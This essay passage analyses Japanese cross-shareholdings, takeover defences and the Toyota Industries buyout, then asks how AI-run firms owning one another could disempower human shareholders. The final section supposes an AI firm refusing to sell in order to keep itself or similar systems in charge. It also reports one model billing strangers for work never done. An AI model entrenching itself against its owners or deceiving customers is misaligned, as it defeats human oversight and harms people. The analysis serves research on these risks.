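In every row, ordinary holders backed the managers with at least three quarters of their shares. Friendly shareholders could account for the whole result only if they owned about 83% of the company, a higher percentage than even the most protected companies had claimed in the 1990s. Many ordinary holders must therefore have preferred the managers to Steel.

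The size of the friendly block still affected how easily Bull-Dog could have lost the vote. Steel would have needed 37% of the ordinary holders' votes if the block was 33%, and more than half if it was 50%. Bull-Dog's block was probably above the market average, because banks raising money in the late 1990s had sold mainly their shares in large companies and kept more of those in smaller borrowers. Puchniak and Nakahigashi credit friendly shareholders and business culture for the near-unanimous support. The arithmetic suggests that they give too little weight to Steel's own answers, which gave shareholders with no ties to Bull-Dog good reason to distrust Steel.

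They also ask why Bull-Dog needed a defence at all if so few shareholders wanted to sell. One reason is that a shareholder who prefers the present managers may still sell if he expects others to, because he doesn't want to be left in a small minority in a company that Steel controls. Voting for the plan let shareholders refuse together. They also risked little, since the plan cost them nothing at Steel's own price.

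### The Supreme Court's test

Japanese law requires a company to treat shareholders equally according to the number and type of their shares. Steel argued that issuing rights that only the other shareholders could use broke this rule. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument on 7 August 2007.

The judges accepted that the principle of equality applied to the rights. But they held that a company could treat one shareholder differently if that shareholder's control would damage the company's value and so harm the shareholders' common interest, provided that the treatment was not unfair or excessive. The shareholders themselves should decide whether this danger existed. A court would respect their decision unless the meeting was improper or they had relied on false information.

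The Supreme Court found the treatment acceptable because Steel had been able to speak at the meeting and would receive a fair price for its rights. The Tokyo High Court had gone further and labelled Steel an abusive acquirer, but the Supreme Court said its own conclusion did not depend on whether this was true.

The court added that a similar plan would normally be extremely unfair if its only purpose was to keep the directors, or particular shareholders who supported them, in control. This exception is hard to apply when friendly shareholders cast the votes. A vote from a supplier that wants to keep its orders counts as a judgment of the company's interest, as does one from a pensioner who distrusts the bidder. A board whose friends hold two thirds of the votes could therefore win shareholder approval without convincing anyone else, although a court could still object to the plan's purpose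 or terms.

Hansen warned in 2008 that a return to large cross-shareholdings, together with defences adopted in advance, could form a "nearly impervious barrier to takeovers". The Tokyo Foundation's *New M&A Rules to Encourage the Selection of Good Managers* (2008) reported that some companies were arranging for friendly shareholders to hold large blocks of shares while the legality of other defences remained in doubt.

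Defences adopted in advance were already common. Typically, the board announces that if anyone seeks more than about 20% of the shares, a special committee will consider whether to issue rights that the bidder cannot use. Takahashi and Sakamoto report that 381 listed companies had adopted defensive measures by the end of July 2007 and that 353 of them had sought shareholder approval. According to Puchniak and Nakahigashi, the proportion of companies on the Tokyo exchange with such a plan peaked at 20.3% in 2011.

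### A new shareholder or a diluted bidder

The two defences moved votes and money in opposite directions:

| | Hokuetsu | Bull-Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved it | The board | Holders of 83.4% of the votes |
| Whose percentage fell | Every existing shareholder except Mitsubishi | Steel only |
| Cash | ¥30.35 billion received from Mitsubishi | About ¥2.3 billion paid to Steel |
| New friendly votes | Mitsubishi's stake rose from 1% to 24.4% | None, but each other holder's percentage rose slightly |
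| Review by the courts | None | Three courts upheld it |

Hokuetsu's managers did not have to win a shareholder vote, so their method was more useful to a board unsure of its shareholders' support. They did need a partner with ¥30 billion to spend, and they depended on that partner afterwards, because a holder of 24.4% can ask for favours and can eventually sell to someone else. Bull-Dog's managers gained no powerful new shareholder, but they risked losing a vote that required a two-thirds majority.

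Hokuetsu's outside shareholders had less say. Oji had made its ¥860 offer conditional on Hokuetsu cancelling the allotment, so once the board went ahead with it, shareholders never had the chance to accept the offer. Euromoney cites Deutsche Bank's view that a merger with Oji would have been best for both companies and for the industry.

### Shareholders, employees or judges

Puchniak and Nakahigashi found no successful hostile takeover in Japan up to early 2018. They argue that scattered but loyal shareholders and a business culture centred on lifelong employees explain this better than the law does. Their best evidence is Livedoor's bid, which failed even though the judges struck down the target's warrants.

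The main difficulty with this argument is that stable holdings had halved by 2006. Puchniak and Nakahigashi reply that the average is misleading, because foreign investors had replaced friendly holders mostly at the largest companies, while smaller companies were more likely to be targets. This is plausible, but to support the argument they would need to measure the stakes that friendly shareholders held in a set of actual targets, and they do not.

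They also emphasise the role of the employees who ran Japanese companies. Most directors had spent their whole careers at one firm and thought of it as a community rather than something to sell. The managers of the banks and insurers that held its shares had similar careers and could be expected to sympathise. In a 2006 survey they cite, 77% of Japanese executives said they would not consider a hostile takeover. At Nippon Broadcasting, 90% of the employees signed a statement against Livedoor.

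This helps to explain why there were so few bids, and perhaps why some shareholders without business ties to a target supported its managers. It does less to explain Hokuetsu. Oji bid even though it was a traditional company itself. Foreign investors, who had no reason to share the feelings of Japanese employees, owned about 25% of Hokuetsu and mostly kept their shares. Even if every tendered share had been theirs, they would have tendered only around a fifth of their holding. They probably kept their shares because they expected the bid to fail once Mitsubishi was committed, whatever they thought of Hokuetsu's managers.

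The claim that judges sympathised with managers because both were career employees fits Bull-Dog but not Livedoor, where the judges ruled against the board. Givens, in *Looking Through the Wrong End of the Telescope*, calls the courts' approach to these defences a "doctrine in search of a philosophy". Uncertainty about which defences the courts will allow can discourage bidders, who have to spend money before they find out.

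The law also mattered more directly than Puchniak and Nakahigashi suggest. Hokuetsu's board could issue shares carrying nearly a quarter of the votes in 17 days without asking its shareholders. If it had needed their approval, Oji could have put its ¥860 offer to them at the same time. The law allowed Hokuetsu's managers to add a friendly shareholder when they needed one, so friendly shareholders and permissive law were not rival explanations in this case.

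Every bid failed, and all three causes were present each time, so the overall record cannot easily show which cause was decisive. But the individual cases suggest that friendly shareholders did most to defeat Livedoor, that Mitsubishi and the rules on issuing shares together defeated Oji, and that Steel failed in large part because ordinary shareholders disliked its bid.

### Managers who choose their shareholders

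Japanese managers also choose their shareholders outside emergencies like Hokuetsu's. According to *The case for management managing ownership*, a 2025 column by Franks, Mayer and colleagues for the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, when a large holder wants to sell, the company buys the shares itself so that they don't scatter across the market. It keeps them until it finds a suitable business partner, then sells them to that partner at a discount. The law did not allow Yowa's managers to do this in 1952.

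The researchers find that other companies have owned just over 20% of the shares of listed Japanese companies throughout this century, even as foreign investors bought heavily. Reciprocal holdings declined, but one-way holdings by business partners replaced them. Counting only reciprocal holdings would therefore exaggerate companies' loss of friendly shareholders.

They also find that share prices rise, on average, when a company buys back a block, when it keeps the shares and when it places them with a partner. They conclude that investors welcome the practice. In their view, the discount compensates the partner for investing in the relationship, which also benefits the other shareholders. They also believe governance reforms have made managers more attentive to those shareholders.

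The price rises are evidence against the idea that every such placement only protects bad managers. They are weaker evidence about how investors view the votes that go to a friendly shareholder. Share prices often rise when a company buys back stock, because it is returning cash, and investors may like a new partner's business while disliking its loyalty to the board. Prices can also rise on average even if managers at some companies placed shares mainly to keep their jobs.

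The researchers themselves defend the practice only where shareholders can still discipline managers who neglect them. Each block of shares that managers place with a partner who will always support them makes that discipline harder.

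## The Toyota Industries buyout, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 the Toyota group announced a plan to buy out the outside shareholders of Toyota Industries, formerly Toyoda Automatic Loom Works and now the world's largest maker of forklifts. The company and Toyota Motor still owned large stakes in each other, almost sixty years after Toyota began placing its shares with friendly holders. The group first offered ¥16,300 a share. After a campaign by the American fund Elliott, it paid ¥20,600 in March 2026.

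The bidder's official filing, Toyota Asset Preparatory's *公開買付届出書* (2026), gives the holdings in both directions:

| Holder | Its stake in Toyota Industries | Toyota Industries' stake in it |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Motor | 24.66% | 9.15% |
| Toyota Fudosan (property) | 5.42% | 19.43% |
| Toyota Tsusho (trading) | 5.09% | 11.19% |
| Denso (car parts) | 4.93% | 6.87% |
| Aisin (car parts) | 2.19% | 3.20% |
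| Akio Toyoda, chairman of Toyota Motor | 0.05% | None |
| Total | 42.34% | |

With 42% of the votes, these six holders could win an ordinary resolution unless the other shareholders cast more than 73% of their votes against it. The six held far less than the two thirds they needed to force the others out. Toyota Motor's stake was just under the 25% at which Toyota Industries would have lost its votes in Toyota Motor.

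### How the group planned to pay

Toyota Fudosan, an unlisted company owned entirely by Toyota group companies, led the buyout. Its chairman is also Akio Toyoda, a grandson of the carmaker's founder. Toyota Fudosan set up a holding company, which owned the bidder. Under the January 2026 plan, Toyota Fudosan would put ¥200 billion into the holding company and Toyoda ¥1 billion. Toyota Motor would add ¥800 billion in exchange for non-voting preferred shares, and three large banks would lend the rest.

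The deal had four main steps:

1. The bidder buys shares from everyone except Toyota Motor through a tender offer.
2. Toyota Motor, Denso, Toyota Tsusho and Aisin buy back their own shares from Toyota Industries at 10% or more below the market price.
3. Toyota Industries combines its shares into units so large that the remaining small holders own only fractions of one. They receive the offer price in cash and stop being shareholders.
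4. Toyota Industries buys back its shares from Toyota Motor, which leaves the bidder as the only owner.

Toyota Motor agreed to sell its shares back to Toyota Industries for ¥16,972 each, while other shareholders were offered ¥20,600. Japanese tax law treats part of the price in such a buyback as a dividend and exempts it from tax, so Toyota Motor would make as much after tax from the buyback as from selling at ¥20,600.

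Toyota Industries' own shareholdings could pay for most of the buyout. The Toyota Industries shares that Toyota Motor did not own cost ¥4.66 trillion at ¥20,600 each. If the investors supplied ¥1 trillion of this, the banks had to lend about ¥3.66 trillion. At 10% below the market prices of 13 January, Toyota Industries' stakes in the four listed companies would bring in ¥4.96 trillion. After paying Toyota Motor ¥1.26 trillion for the shares in step 4, it would have ¥3.70 trillion left before tax, about as much as the banks had lent.

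### From ¥16,300 to ¥20,600

News of the plan leaked on 25 April 2025, and by 2 June Toyota Industries' share price had risen from ¥13,225 to ¥18,260. Toyota Fudosan privately proposed ¥14,646 a share on 30 April, then ¥15,507 and ¥16,300. Toyota Industries asked for more each time. The offer announced on 3 June was ¥16,300, which was 23% above the price before the leak but 11% below the 2 June price. Transport Topics' *Toyota Group to Privatize Toyota Industries for $33 Billion* reports that Kenta Kon, who held senior posts at both Toyota Motor and Toyota Fudosan, defended the offer by pointing to the price before the leak. Toyota Industries' board supported the buyout but did not advise shareholders to sell.

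Approvals from foreign regulators took until January. Meanwhile, the shares Toyota Industries owned rose sharply, and in December it asked for a higher price. Toyota Fudosan replied that it should not have to pay more because the stock market had risen, especially as Toyota Industries had cut its profit forecast after settling an American lawsuit over forklift engines. It nevertheless raised its offer from ¥17,000 on 25 December to ¥18,800 on 12 January, and Toyota Industries' board then recommended the offer.

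The filing gives enough share prices to compare each offer with the value of the four listed stakes:

| Per Toyota Industries share | June 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | ¥16,300 | ¥18,800 | ¥20,600 |
| Stakes in the four listed group companies | ¥13,200 | ¥18,350 | ¥18,350 (January prices) |
| Left for everything else | ¥3,100 | ¥450 | ¥2,250 |
| Total cost of the buyout | ¥4.7 trillion | ¥5.4 trillion | ¥5.9 trillion |

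The stakes had gained over ¥5,000 per share in value by January, while the offer had risen by only ¥2,500. This comparison leaves out debts, tax and the 10% discount, which affect the stakes' worth to a shareholder. Even so, ¥450 was very little for the forklift, car parts and textile machinery businesses.

Elliott Investment Management's *Elliott Letter to Shareholders of Toyota Industries Corporation* (2026), dated 18 January, put the company's net assets at ¥20,696 a share in June 2025 and ¥26,134 in January 2026. Elliott refused to sell its shares and urged other shareholders to do the same. It also claimed that the company could be worth more than ¥40,000 a share by 2028 if it sold its cross-shareholdings, stopped overinvesting in car parts and ran its factories better.

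The 2028 figure depends on changes that the managers might not have made or that might not have worked. Elliott's case was stronger on the listed stakes, because anyone could look up their value. Toyota Fudosan's complaint about the rising market is weak for these stakes, because shareholders who kept their Toyota Industries shares would have benefited from the rise. A fair price therefore had to include that gain, after tax.

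### Which shareholders counted as independent

Insiders who want to buy the rest of a company can use their own votes to push through a low price. A common safeguard is to require acceptance by a "majority of the minority", the holders of more than half of the shares not owned by the buyer's side. Toyota Industries' board said the offer met this standard.

The bidder had promised to buy no shares unless holders tendered at least 126.2 million, or 42.01% of the company. It chose this minimum because 42.01% plus Toyota Motor's 24.66% would make up the two-thirds majority needed to force out the remaining holders. Toyota Fudosan and Akio Toyoda together held 16.4 million of the 126.2 million shares, so other holders had to tender the remaining 109.8 million.

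Whether that amounted to a majority depended on Denso, Toyota Tsusho and Aisin. If they counted as independent, the minority owned 209.9 million shares:

109.8 / 209.9 = 52.3%

The three companies owned 36.7 million shares and had told Toyota Fudosan by email, before the first announcement, that they intended to tender. If they belonged to the buyer's side, their shares must come off both numbers:

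(109.8 − 36.7) / (209.9 − 36.7) = 73.1 / 173.2 = 42.2%

The bid could then succeed even if holders of almost 58% of the independent shares refused. Requiring a majority of those shares would have meant a minimum of 139.8 million shares, or 46.5% of the company.

Bloomberg's *Investors Call for More Transparency in Toyota Industries Buyout* (2025) reports that more than two dozen investors wrote to the companies in August. According to Tiger Brokers' *Investors call for greater disclosure in Toyota's buyout of group company*, they objected to this way of counting, and Elliott repeated the objection in January.

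The group's position has some merit. Denso, Toyota Tsusho and Aisin are separate listed companies with their own shareholders, and none had signed a contract to tender. As sellers, they also gained from a higher price.

But they gained from the buyout in another way, because it let each of them buy back its own shares at a discount. At January prices Toyota Industries' stake in Toyota Tsusho was worth ¥692 billion, so a 10% discount saved Toyota Tsusho ¥69 billion. It owned 15.3 million Toyota Industries shares. To make the same amount from a better offer, it would have needed an extra ¥4,500 a share:

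| | Value of a 10% discount on its own shares | Equivalent rise in the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Tsusho | ¥69 billion | ¥4,500 |
| Denso | ¥41 billion | ¥2,800 |
| Aisin | ¥7 billion | ¥1,100 |

Toyota Tsusho would have done better by accepting ¥16,300 than by holding out for ¥20,600 and losing the deal. Companies often buy back large blocks at a discount, and Toyota Industries saved tax by selling this way, which explains at least part of the discount. But in December 2025 an outside party made a binding offer for Toyota Industries' whole stake in one of the three companies, at a higher price than the company itself would pay. Toyota Industries' board turned it down because accepting would have made the buyout hard to complete. Elliott pointed out that the board was treating the three companies as independent of the deal, even though it could not easily go ahead without them.

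The critics were right about the three companies because, unlike outside shareholders of Toyota Industries, the companies stood on both sides of the transaction.

Other friendly holders complicated the count further. By 14 January another thirteen, with 4.14% between them, had said they intended to tender. They included the parts maker JTEKT and three insurers that together owned 2.85%. An insurer with no other part in the deal has a better claim to be independent than Denso does, but many of its kind had long served as stable shareholders. The last column of the next table uses the final result and assumes that everyone who had announced an intention to tender did so, along with Akio Toyoda:

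| Holders left out of the minority | Shares in the minority | Proportion the bidder needed | Proportion that tendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Motor, Toyota Fudosan and Akio Toyoda | 209.9 million | 52.3% | 83% |
| Also Denso, Toyota Tsusho and Aisin | 173.2 million | 42.2% | 80% |
| Also the thirteen other holders | 160.8 million | 37.7% | 78% |

At ¥20,600, the offer won a clear majority by any definition, but the definition had mattered earlier, while the price was still open. Opponents had to withhold 100 million shares to defeat the bid, when 87 million would have been enough under a true majority rule. Elliott owned about 21 million, so the Toyota group's way of counting raised the number of shares Elliott needed other holders to withhold by about a fifth, from about 66 million to about 79 million.

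### The committee that was meant to protect the minority

A special committee of three outside directors examined the offer for Toyota Industries. One was an adviser to Tokio Marine & Nichido, an insurer that owned 0.67% of Toyota Industries and was among the thirteen holders. That tie gave the director no obvious reason to want a low price.

In June 2025 the committee found the terms fair. The first offer, ¥16,300 a share, fell within its advisers' estimates of the company's value, and the board called the premium reasonable compared with those in thirteen other large buyouts. But the premium was below the median for those deals on every measure the board gave. The offer was 23.3% above the last price before the leak, compared with a median of 26.0%, and 33.3% above the six-month average, compared with a median of 44.6%.

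The committee and the board bargained harder in January. They rejected ¥18,600 on the 9th as too low for minority shareholders, then accepted ¥18,800 four days later because they had concluded that Toyota Fudosan would go no higher. The price was again within the advisers' estimates and higher than the shares had ever traded.

The board also found the lack of any rival bid since June reassuring. This was poor evidence about the price, because the group's holdings made a rival bid almost pointless. A rival who bought every share outside the group would have had 57.7% of the votes, enough to elect the board but too few to take the company private. Toyota Motor had also agreed not to sell its shares to anyone else.

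Elliott also complained about the advisers. Mitsubishi UFJ Morgan Stanley advised the committee, SMBC Nikko advised the company, and affiliates of both were lending money to the bidder. A bank that expects to earn interest on a buyout loan has a reason to want the buyout to happen, but this does not show that either adviser changed its estimate.

The strongest evidence against the committee is that Toyota Fudosan offered ¥1,800 more seven weeks after the committee accepted ¥18,800 as the final price. The committee could have held out for a higher price because its approval and the board's recommendation were both conditions for opening the offer, although the bidder could waive them.

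Japan's rules on buyouts had become stricter by then. The economy ministry had published guidelines on fair buyouts in 2019 and on takeovers in 2023, and in July 2025 the Tokyo Stock Exchange revised its listing rules on management buyouts and the conversion of listed companies into subsidiaries. According to the bidder's filing, this deal was neither a management buyout nor a bid by a controlling shareholder, since Toyota Industries' managers were not investing and Toyota Fudosan was not its parent. The companies adopted the committee, the outside valuations and the minority test anyway. It was reasonable for Elliott to call the case a test of the new standards, because a company could take all these steps and still end up with a price that its largest independent shareholder rejected.

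### What Elliott could obtain

The bidder planned to close the offer on 12 February but extended it. Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Changes to the Tender Offer Conditions for Toyota Industries Corporation* (2026) reports that holders had tendered about 93.8 million shares, 32.4 million below the minimum. If these included all the shares held by Toyota Fudosan, Toyoda and the three affiliates, independent holders had tendered only about 24% of their shares. Some holders probably meant to tender on the last day, but the bidder could not be sure of that.

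On 1 March Elliott signed an agreement to tender its shares at ¥20,600 each. Jiji Press' *Toyota Raises Tender Offer Price for Toyota Industries* puts Elliott's stake at roughly 7%. When the offer closed on 23 March, shareholders had tendered 191.1 million shares, or 63.6% of the company. Together with Toyota Motor's stake, this gave the buyer's side 88%, enough to be certain of winning the vote to force out the remaining shareholders. Toyota Industries called that vote for 12 May. Adnkronos' *Toyota’s Tender Offer for Toyota Industries Ends in Success* (2026) describes the purchase as one of the largest buyouts ever in Japan.

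Raising the offer from ¥16,300 to ¥20,600 a share gave shareholders other than the five group companies and Akio Toyoda an extra ¥745 billion, of which ¥312 billion came after the committee had accepted ¥18,800. The final price was still 21% below Elliott's January estimate. It almost exactly matched what Elliott thought the company had been worth in June 2025, so by Elliott's estimates the group kept all of the later gain.

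Toyota Motor's *Notice Concerning Changes to Terms and Conditions of the Tender Offer* (2026) takes a more favourable view. A committee advising Toyota Motor's board reasoned that ¥20,600 must be fair because Toyota Fudosan had negotiated it at arm's length with Elliott, a large shareholder. Elliott did want a high price, and the other sellers received the same price. But a fund may settle for less than it thinks a company is worth if it would otherwise remain a minority shareholder in a company the group dominates. The committee had also considered the earlier price of ¥18,800 fair.

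Elliott won a large increase in the buyout price with about 7% of Toyota Industries, while T. Boone Pickens had got nothing from Koito with 26.4% of its shares. Elliott had more leverage because Toyota Fudosan wanted to own the whole company and needed shares that outsiders could refuse to sell. At Koito, the friendly shareholders already had all the votes they needed and could wait for Pickens to leave.

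That refusal gave Elliott no influence over the company's future. Its plan for an independent Toyota Industries needed a board that supported it, and the group's 42% made a contested election very hard to win. Outside shareholders could have stopped the buyout, but the same managers would have stayed in charge, backed by the same friendly shareholders. Reuters' *Toyota's buyout deal is a bigger win for Elliott than for governance* calls the raised offer "hardly a stunning victory for governance" because it did not address complaints about the treatment of minority shareholders.

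### Private ownership in place of cross-shareholdings

Toyota (2025) presented the buyout as part of a review of the group's shareholdings that began in the 2023 financial year. It wanted Toyota Industries to lead the group's work on moving goods, including driverless forklifts and logistics software. Toyota Motor decided not to be the buyer, arguing that it might judge the forklift business too much from a carmaker's point of view.

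According to the filing, the buyout would also let Toyota Industries share more technology, staff and business with the rest of the group. As a listed company, it had to consider its independence and its minority shareholders, which limited such sharing. Its board looked forward to making quick decisions under shareholders who shared its values, without pressure for short-term profits.

These may be good reasons for private ownership, since cooperation that benefits the whole group can be hard to arrange when one company has outside shareholders who bear part of the cost. But those shareholders are also the most likely to object when the cooperation is a bad deal for their company. Elliott claimed that Toyota Industries had tied up nearly ¥1 trillion in a car business that earned very low returns and mainly served Toyota Motor. If that was true, the buyout left the problem in place and removed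 the shareholders who were complaining about it, at a price they had accepted.

Toyota Industries' managers are now safe from any hostile bidder because the company's shares are no longer on the market. They also obtained an agreement that obliges the new owner, Toyota Fudosan, to respect the company's freedom of management, keep its name and not worsen employees' conditions because of the deal. Toyota Fudosan said it had no plans to change the executive team.

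It nevertheless has the power to replace them. Under the plan in Toyota Fudosan's *株式会社豊田自動織機（証券コード：6201）の株券等に対する公開買付けの開始予定に関するお知らせ* (2025), Toyota Fudosan would own 99.44% of the holding company's voting shares and Akio Toyoda 0.56%. Kon said that Toyoda's investment showed commitment to the deal and was not about control. The size of the investment supports this, since ¥1 billion bought almost no votes and was less than Toyoda would receive for his existing shares. Toyoda's influence comes from chairing both Toyota Fudosan and Toyota Motor. Toyota Fudosan has no outside shareholders, only group companies, so the managers of those companies can still decide together who runs Toyota Industries.

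The buyout had the opposite effect on the four listed companies. The plan leaves Toyota Industries with no shares in any of them, and shares that a company has bought back carry no votes. If friendly shareholders owned 50% of Toyota Motor before the deal, including Toyota Industries' 9.15%, they would own

(50 − 9.15) / (100 − 9.15) = 45.0%

afterwards. Toyota Tsusho would lose an even larger friendly holding. Outside shareholders thus gained some voting power at the carmaker and its listed affiliates, and lost all of it at Toyota Industries.

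## What would carry over to AI-run firms that own each other

The managers in the Japanese cases were all people who could lose their jobs. In an AI-run firm, AI systems make the main business decisions, whoever the legal directors are. If such firms owned most of one another's shares, their human shareholders might lose their influence over management, as outside shareholders in Japan did. No such group of firms is known to exist, so the evidence comes from the small businesses that AI systems have run so far.

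### Businesses run by AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), began with vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while people helped with restocking and other physical tasks. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though people regularly stepped in. The AI developer Anthropic, which had one of the machines, concluded that its agents still needed substantial human support, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

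AI-run stores and cafés followed the vending machine in Anthropic's office within about a year (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). At a San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna chooses the products and sets the prices (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Luna also interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Their legal employer appears to be Andon Labs, judging by Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026).

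On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs launched fifteen online businesses, five for each of three leading AI models. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and 77 hours. All fifteen lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rules and the sales.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
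| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra lost the least because it did the least, spending only $65 per business on advertising. It asked for human help 21 times, although the rules didn't allow any, and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. The fifteen businesses lost $2,742 in total, excluding the cost of running the models. However, few new businesses make a profit in three days, and Claude's businesses did find paying customers.

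Another group's test went worse. Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026). After 72 hours they had earned nothing. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its service providers blocked them, then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

Models do better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending business, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average balance of $15,515. In July 2026 the start-up Skyfall was planning a larger, real test. It would buy a company and give an AI system the authority to try to double the company's revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026).

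AI systems can already make most of the daily decisions in a small business, but people still supply the money, set the rules and can close the business. These businesses also had no scattered shareholders for an AI system to ignore. Any account of how AI-run firms would treat one another as shareholders has to rely on a hypothetical case.

### Eleven firms that own 52% of one another

If eleven AI-run firms of equal size each owned 5.2% of each of the other ten, the group would have 10 × 5.2% = 52% of the votes in every firm, and people would have 48%. As with the 27 companies, people would still have the whole economic interest in the group.

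A majority of shareholder votes can elect and remove directors in Japan. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* also lets a majority remove directors in Delaware, the American state where many large companies are registered.

Neither Delaware nor Japan would cancel the group's votes. Under the Delaware Code, a corporation loses the votes on its shares in a company only if that company holds a majority of the corporation's own votes. Japan's rule applies at a quarter. A 5.2% stake is far below Delaware's threshold and also below Japan's.

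Some places allow even a subsidiary to vote shares in its parent. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018), a law review article on companies controlled by software, cites Sea Containers, whose subsidiaries could vote the shares they held in it under Bermuda law. In 1993 an American court observed that this had "effectively insulated the Company from new hostile takeover bids."

The people with 48% would keep several rights:

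| What they might want to do | Could they? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sell their shares | Yes | A buyer gets at most 48% of the votes |
| Sue the directors | Yes | Winning does not change who runs the firm |
| Receive dividends | Only those declared | They cannot force a higher one |
| Block a merger or a change to the articles | Yes, in Japan | They need more than a third of the votes cast |
| Obtain an overdue annual meeting | Yes, in Delaware | They need a court order |
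| Replace the directors | No | The group outvotes them by 52 to 48 |

Under the Delaware Code, any shareholder can ask a court to order an overdue annual meeting, and whatever shares attend it form a quorum. The ten friendly firms would therefore have to attend and vote to keep the directors in office, because the people would win the election if the firms stayed away.

Suing is most useful against unfair deals between group members. In Delaware, directors and controlling shareholders have a defence if disinterested directors or shareholders properly approved the deal, or if it was fair. A suit could recover money or stop a particular deal, but it would leave the same board to negotiate the next one.

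The right to dividends is worth little if the directors declare none. The people would then own a growing claim on the group's profits but could turn it into cash only by selling to another investor in the same position.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a similar outcome for whole economies, which they call relative disempowerment. People remain wealthy, perhaps because they own capital, but have less and less influence over economic decisions. The researchers argue that competition would push companies to hand decisions to AI systems, since companies that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind. They add that some AI systems may effectively own themselves.

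The eleven-firm hypothetical extends the original argument. In it, ordinary voting rules would separate people's wealth from their influence even if AI systems owned nothing.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The hypothetical depends on at least some of that progress, because firms with losses like those of the fifteen businesses would soon have to ask people for more money.

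### The premises of the comparison

The argument that the human shareholders would lose control has four premises:

1. The group holds a majority of the votes in each firm.
2. The members vote to keep one another's managers.
3. The members do not sell to a bidder.
4. No lender or regulator removes the managers instead.

Japanese groups often did not hold a majority on their own, as the first premise requires, and needed banks, insurers and suppliers outside the group to make one up. AI-run firms could reach 52% without spending cash by issuing shares to one another. But human shareholders would hold all the votes at the start and could replace a board that proposed this plan. They might not be able to do so in time if the board could issue the shares without their approval, as Hokuetsu's board was able to do.

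The second premise held against outsiders such as T. Boone Pickens, but it did not always hold within a group, as the dismissals at Mazda and Mitsukoshi showed. Ten AI-run firms could likewise vote out the managers of the eleventh. This would help the people who hold 48% only if their interests happened to match those of the ten firms.

### Whether an AI-run firm would refuse to sell

A 52% block made up of ten 5.2% stakes is fragile, because a bidder who has bought all the shares held by people needs only one firm to sell to reach 53.2%. The 27 companies would have lost their majority to such a bidder only after two sales.

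Japanese managers kept the promise not to sell partly because they could lose their jobs in a takeover. An AI system has no salary or pension to protect. If it is told to maximise its own firm's profit, it should sell whenever the premium is worth more than the business it would lose.

Suppose each firm is worth 100, so that a 5.2% stake is worth 5.2 and a 30% premium on it is 1.56. At a discount rate of 8%, a firm should refuse only if its trade with the target earns it more than

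0.08 × 1.56 = 0.125

a year. A firm with little trade to lose would sell, and one such firm is enough to end the block. On this point, AI-run firms that simply pursued profit would protect one another less well than Japanese companies did.

The premise is more plausible if the firms depend on one another's business. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described such an economy in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In Critch's story, companies automate their management and then trade more and more with each other. Together they form a "production web" that can run without anything from other companies. By the time people agree that the web is harming them, they rely on it too much to stop it.

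Critch's companies depend on one another through trade, without any need for cross-shareholdings. Adding shareholdings is a further step, but the trade would give each firm a reason to keep its shares. If each firm in the example earned 1 a year from its trade with each of the others, it should refuse any premium below

1 / (0.08 × 5.2) = 240%

This assumes, as with the Japanese parts maker, that selling the shares would end the trade. A bidder who promised to keep buying from the seller could succeed with a much lower offer.

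An AI system might also refuse to sell its shares because it was trying to keep itself or similar systems in charge. This motive would hold the block together more firmly than profit alone could. But it requires a goal that the firm's owners did not ask for, and cross-shareholding itself would not create that goal.

### If every firm used the same model

Japanese managers relied on promises because none could be sure what the others would do. LoPucki notes that copies of an algorithm share the same code, so each copy can predict what another will do by examining its own code. Firms that used the same model might therefore support one another without promising to. This could make them harder to sue, because a shareholder who wanted a court to treat the ten firms as one controlling group would probably have to show some understanding among them.

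Copies of the same AI system may still make different decisions, however, because each has its own firm's instructions and information, and their firms may have opposite interests in a sale. In Andon Labs' latest test, the five businesses that Claude ran sold different things and lost between $95 and $503 each. The five that Astra ran also had different products, but none made a sale. A model may therefore show similar habits in every firm it runs while making different choices for each.

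How far the firms think alike affects how reliable the block is. For example, each of the ten friendly firms might have a 95% chance of staying loyal in a takeover fight. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay loyal is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they always decide alike, it is 95%. Larger stakes also make the block safer, because it can then survive some sales:

| Stake in each other firm | Group's total | Sales it can survive | Chance it holds, independent decisions | Chance it holds, identical decisions |
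|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | 52% | None | 60% | 95% |
| 5.6% | 56% | One | 91% | 95% |
| 6.3% | 63% | Two | 99% | 95% |
| 7.2% | 72% | Three | 99.9% | 95% |

A shared model makes a bare majority much more dependable but a large block slightly less so. Independent firms are unlikely to desert in large numbers, whereas ten firms that always decide alike would all desert in the remaining 5% of cases. Toyota's target of 70% provided a similar margin for disloyal shareholders without requiring them to decide alike.

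If all eleven firms used the same model, its developer could also change how they voted by changing the model, and so choose their directors without owning any shares. The managers would then be safe from the human shareholders but would answer to the developer, much as Koito's managers had more to fear from Toyota than from Pickens.

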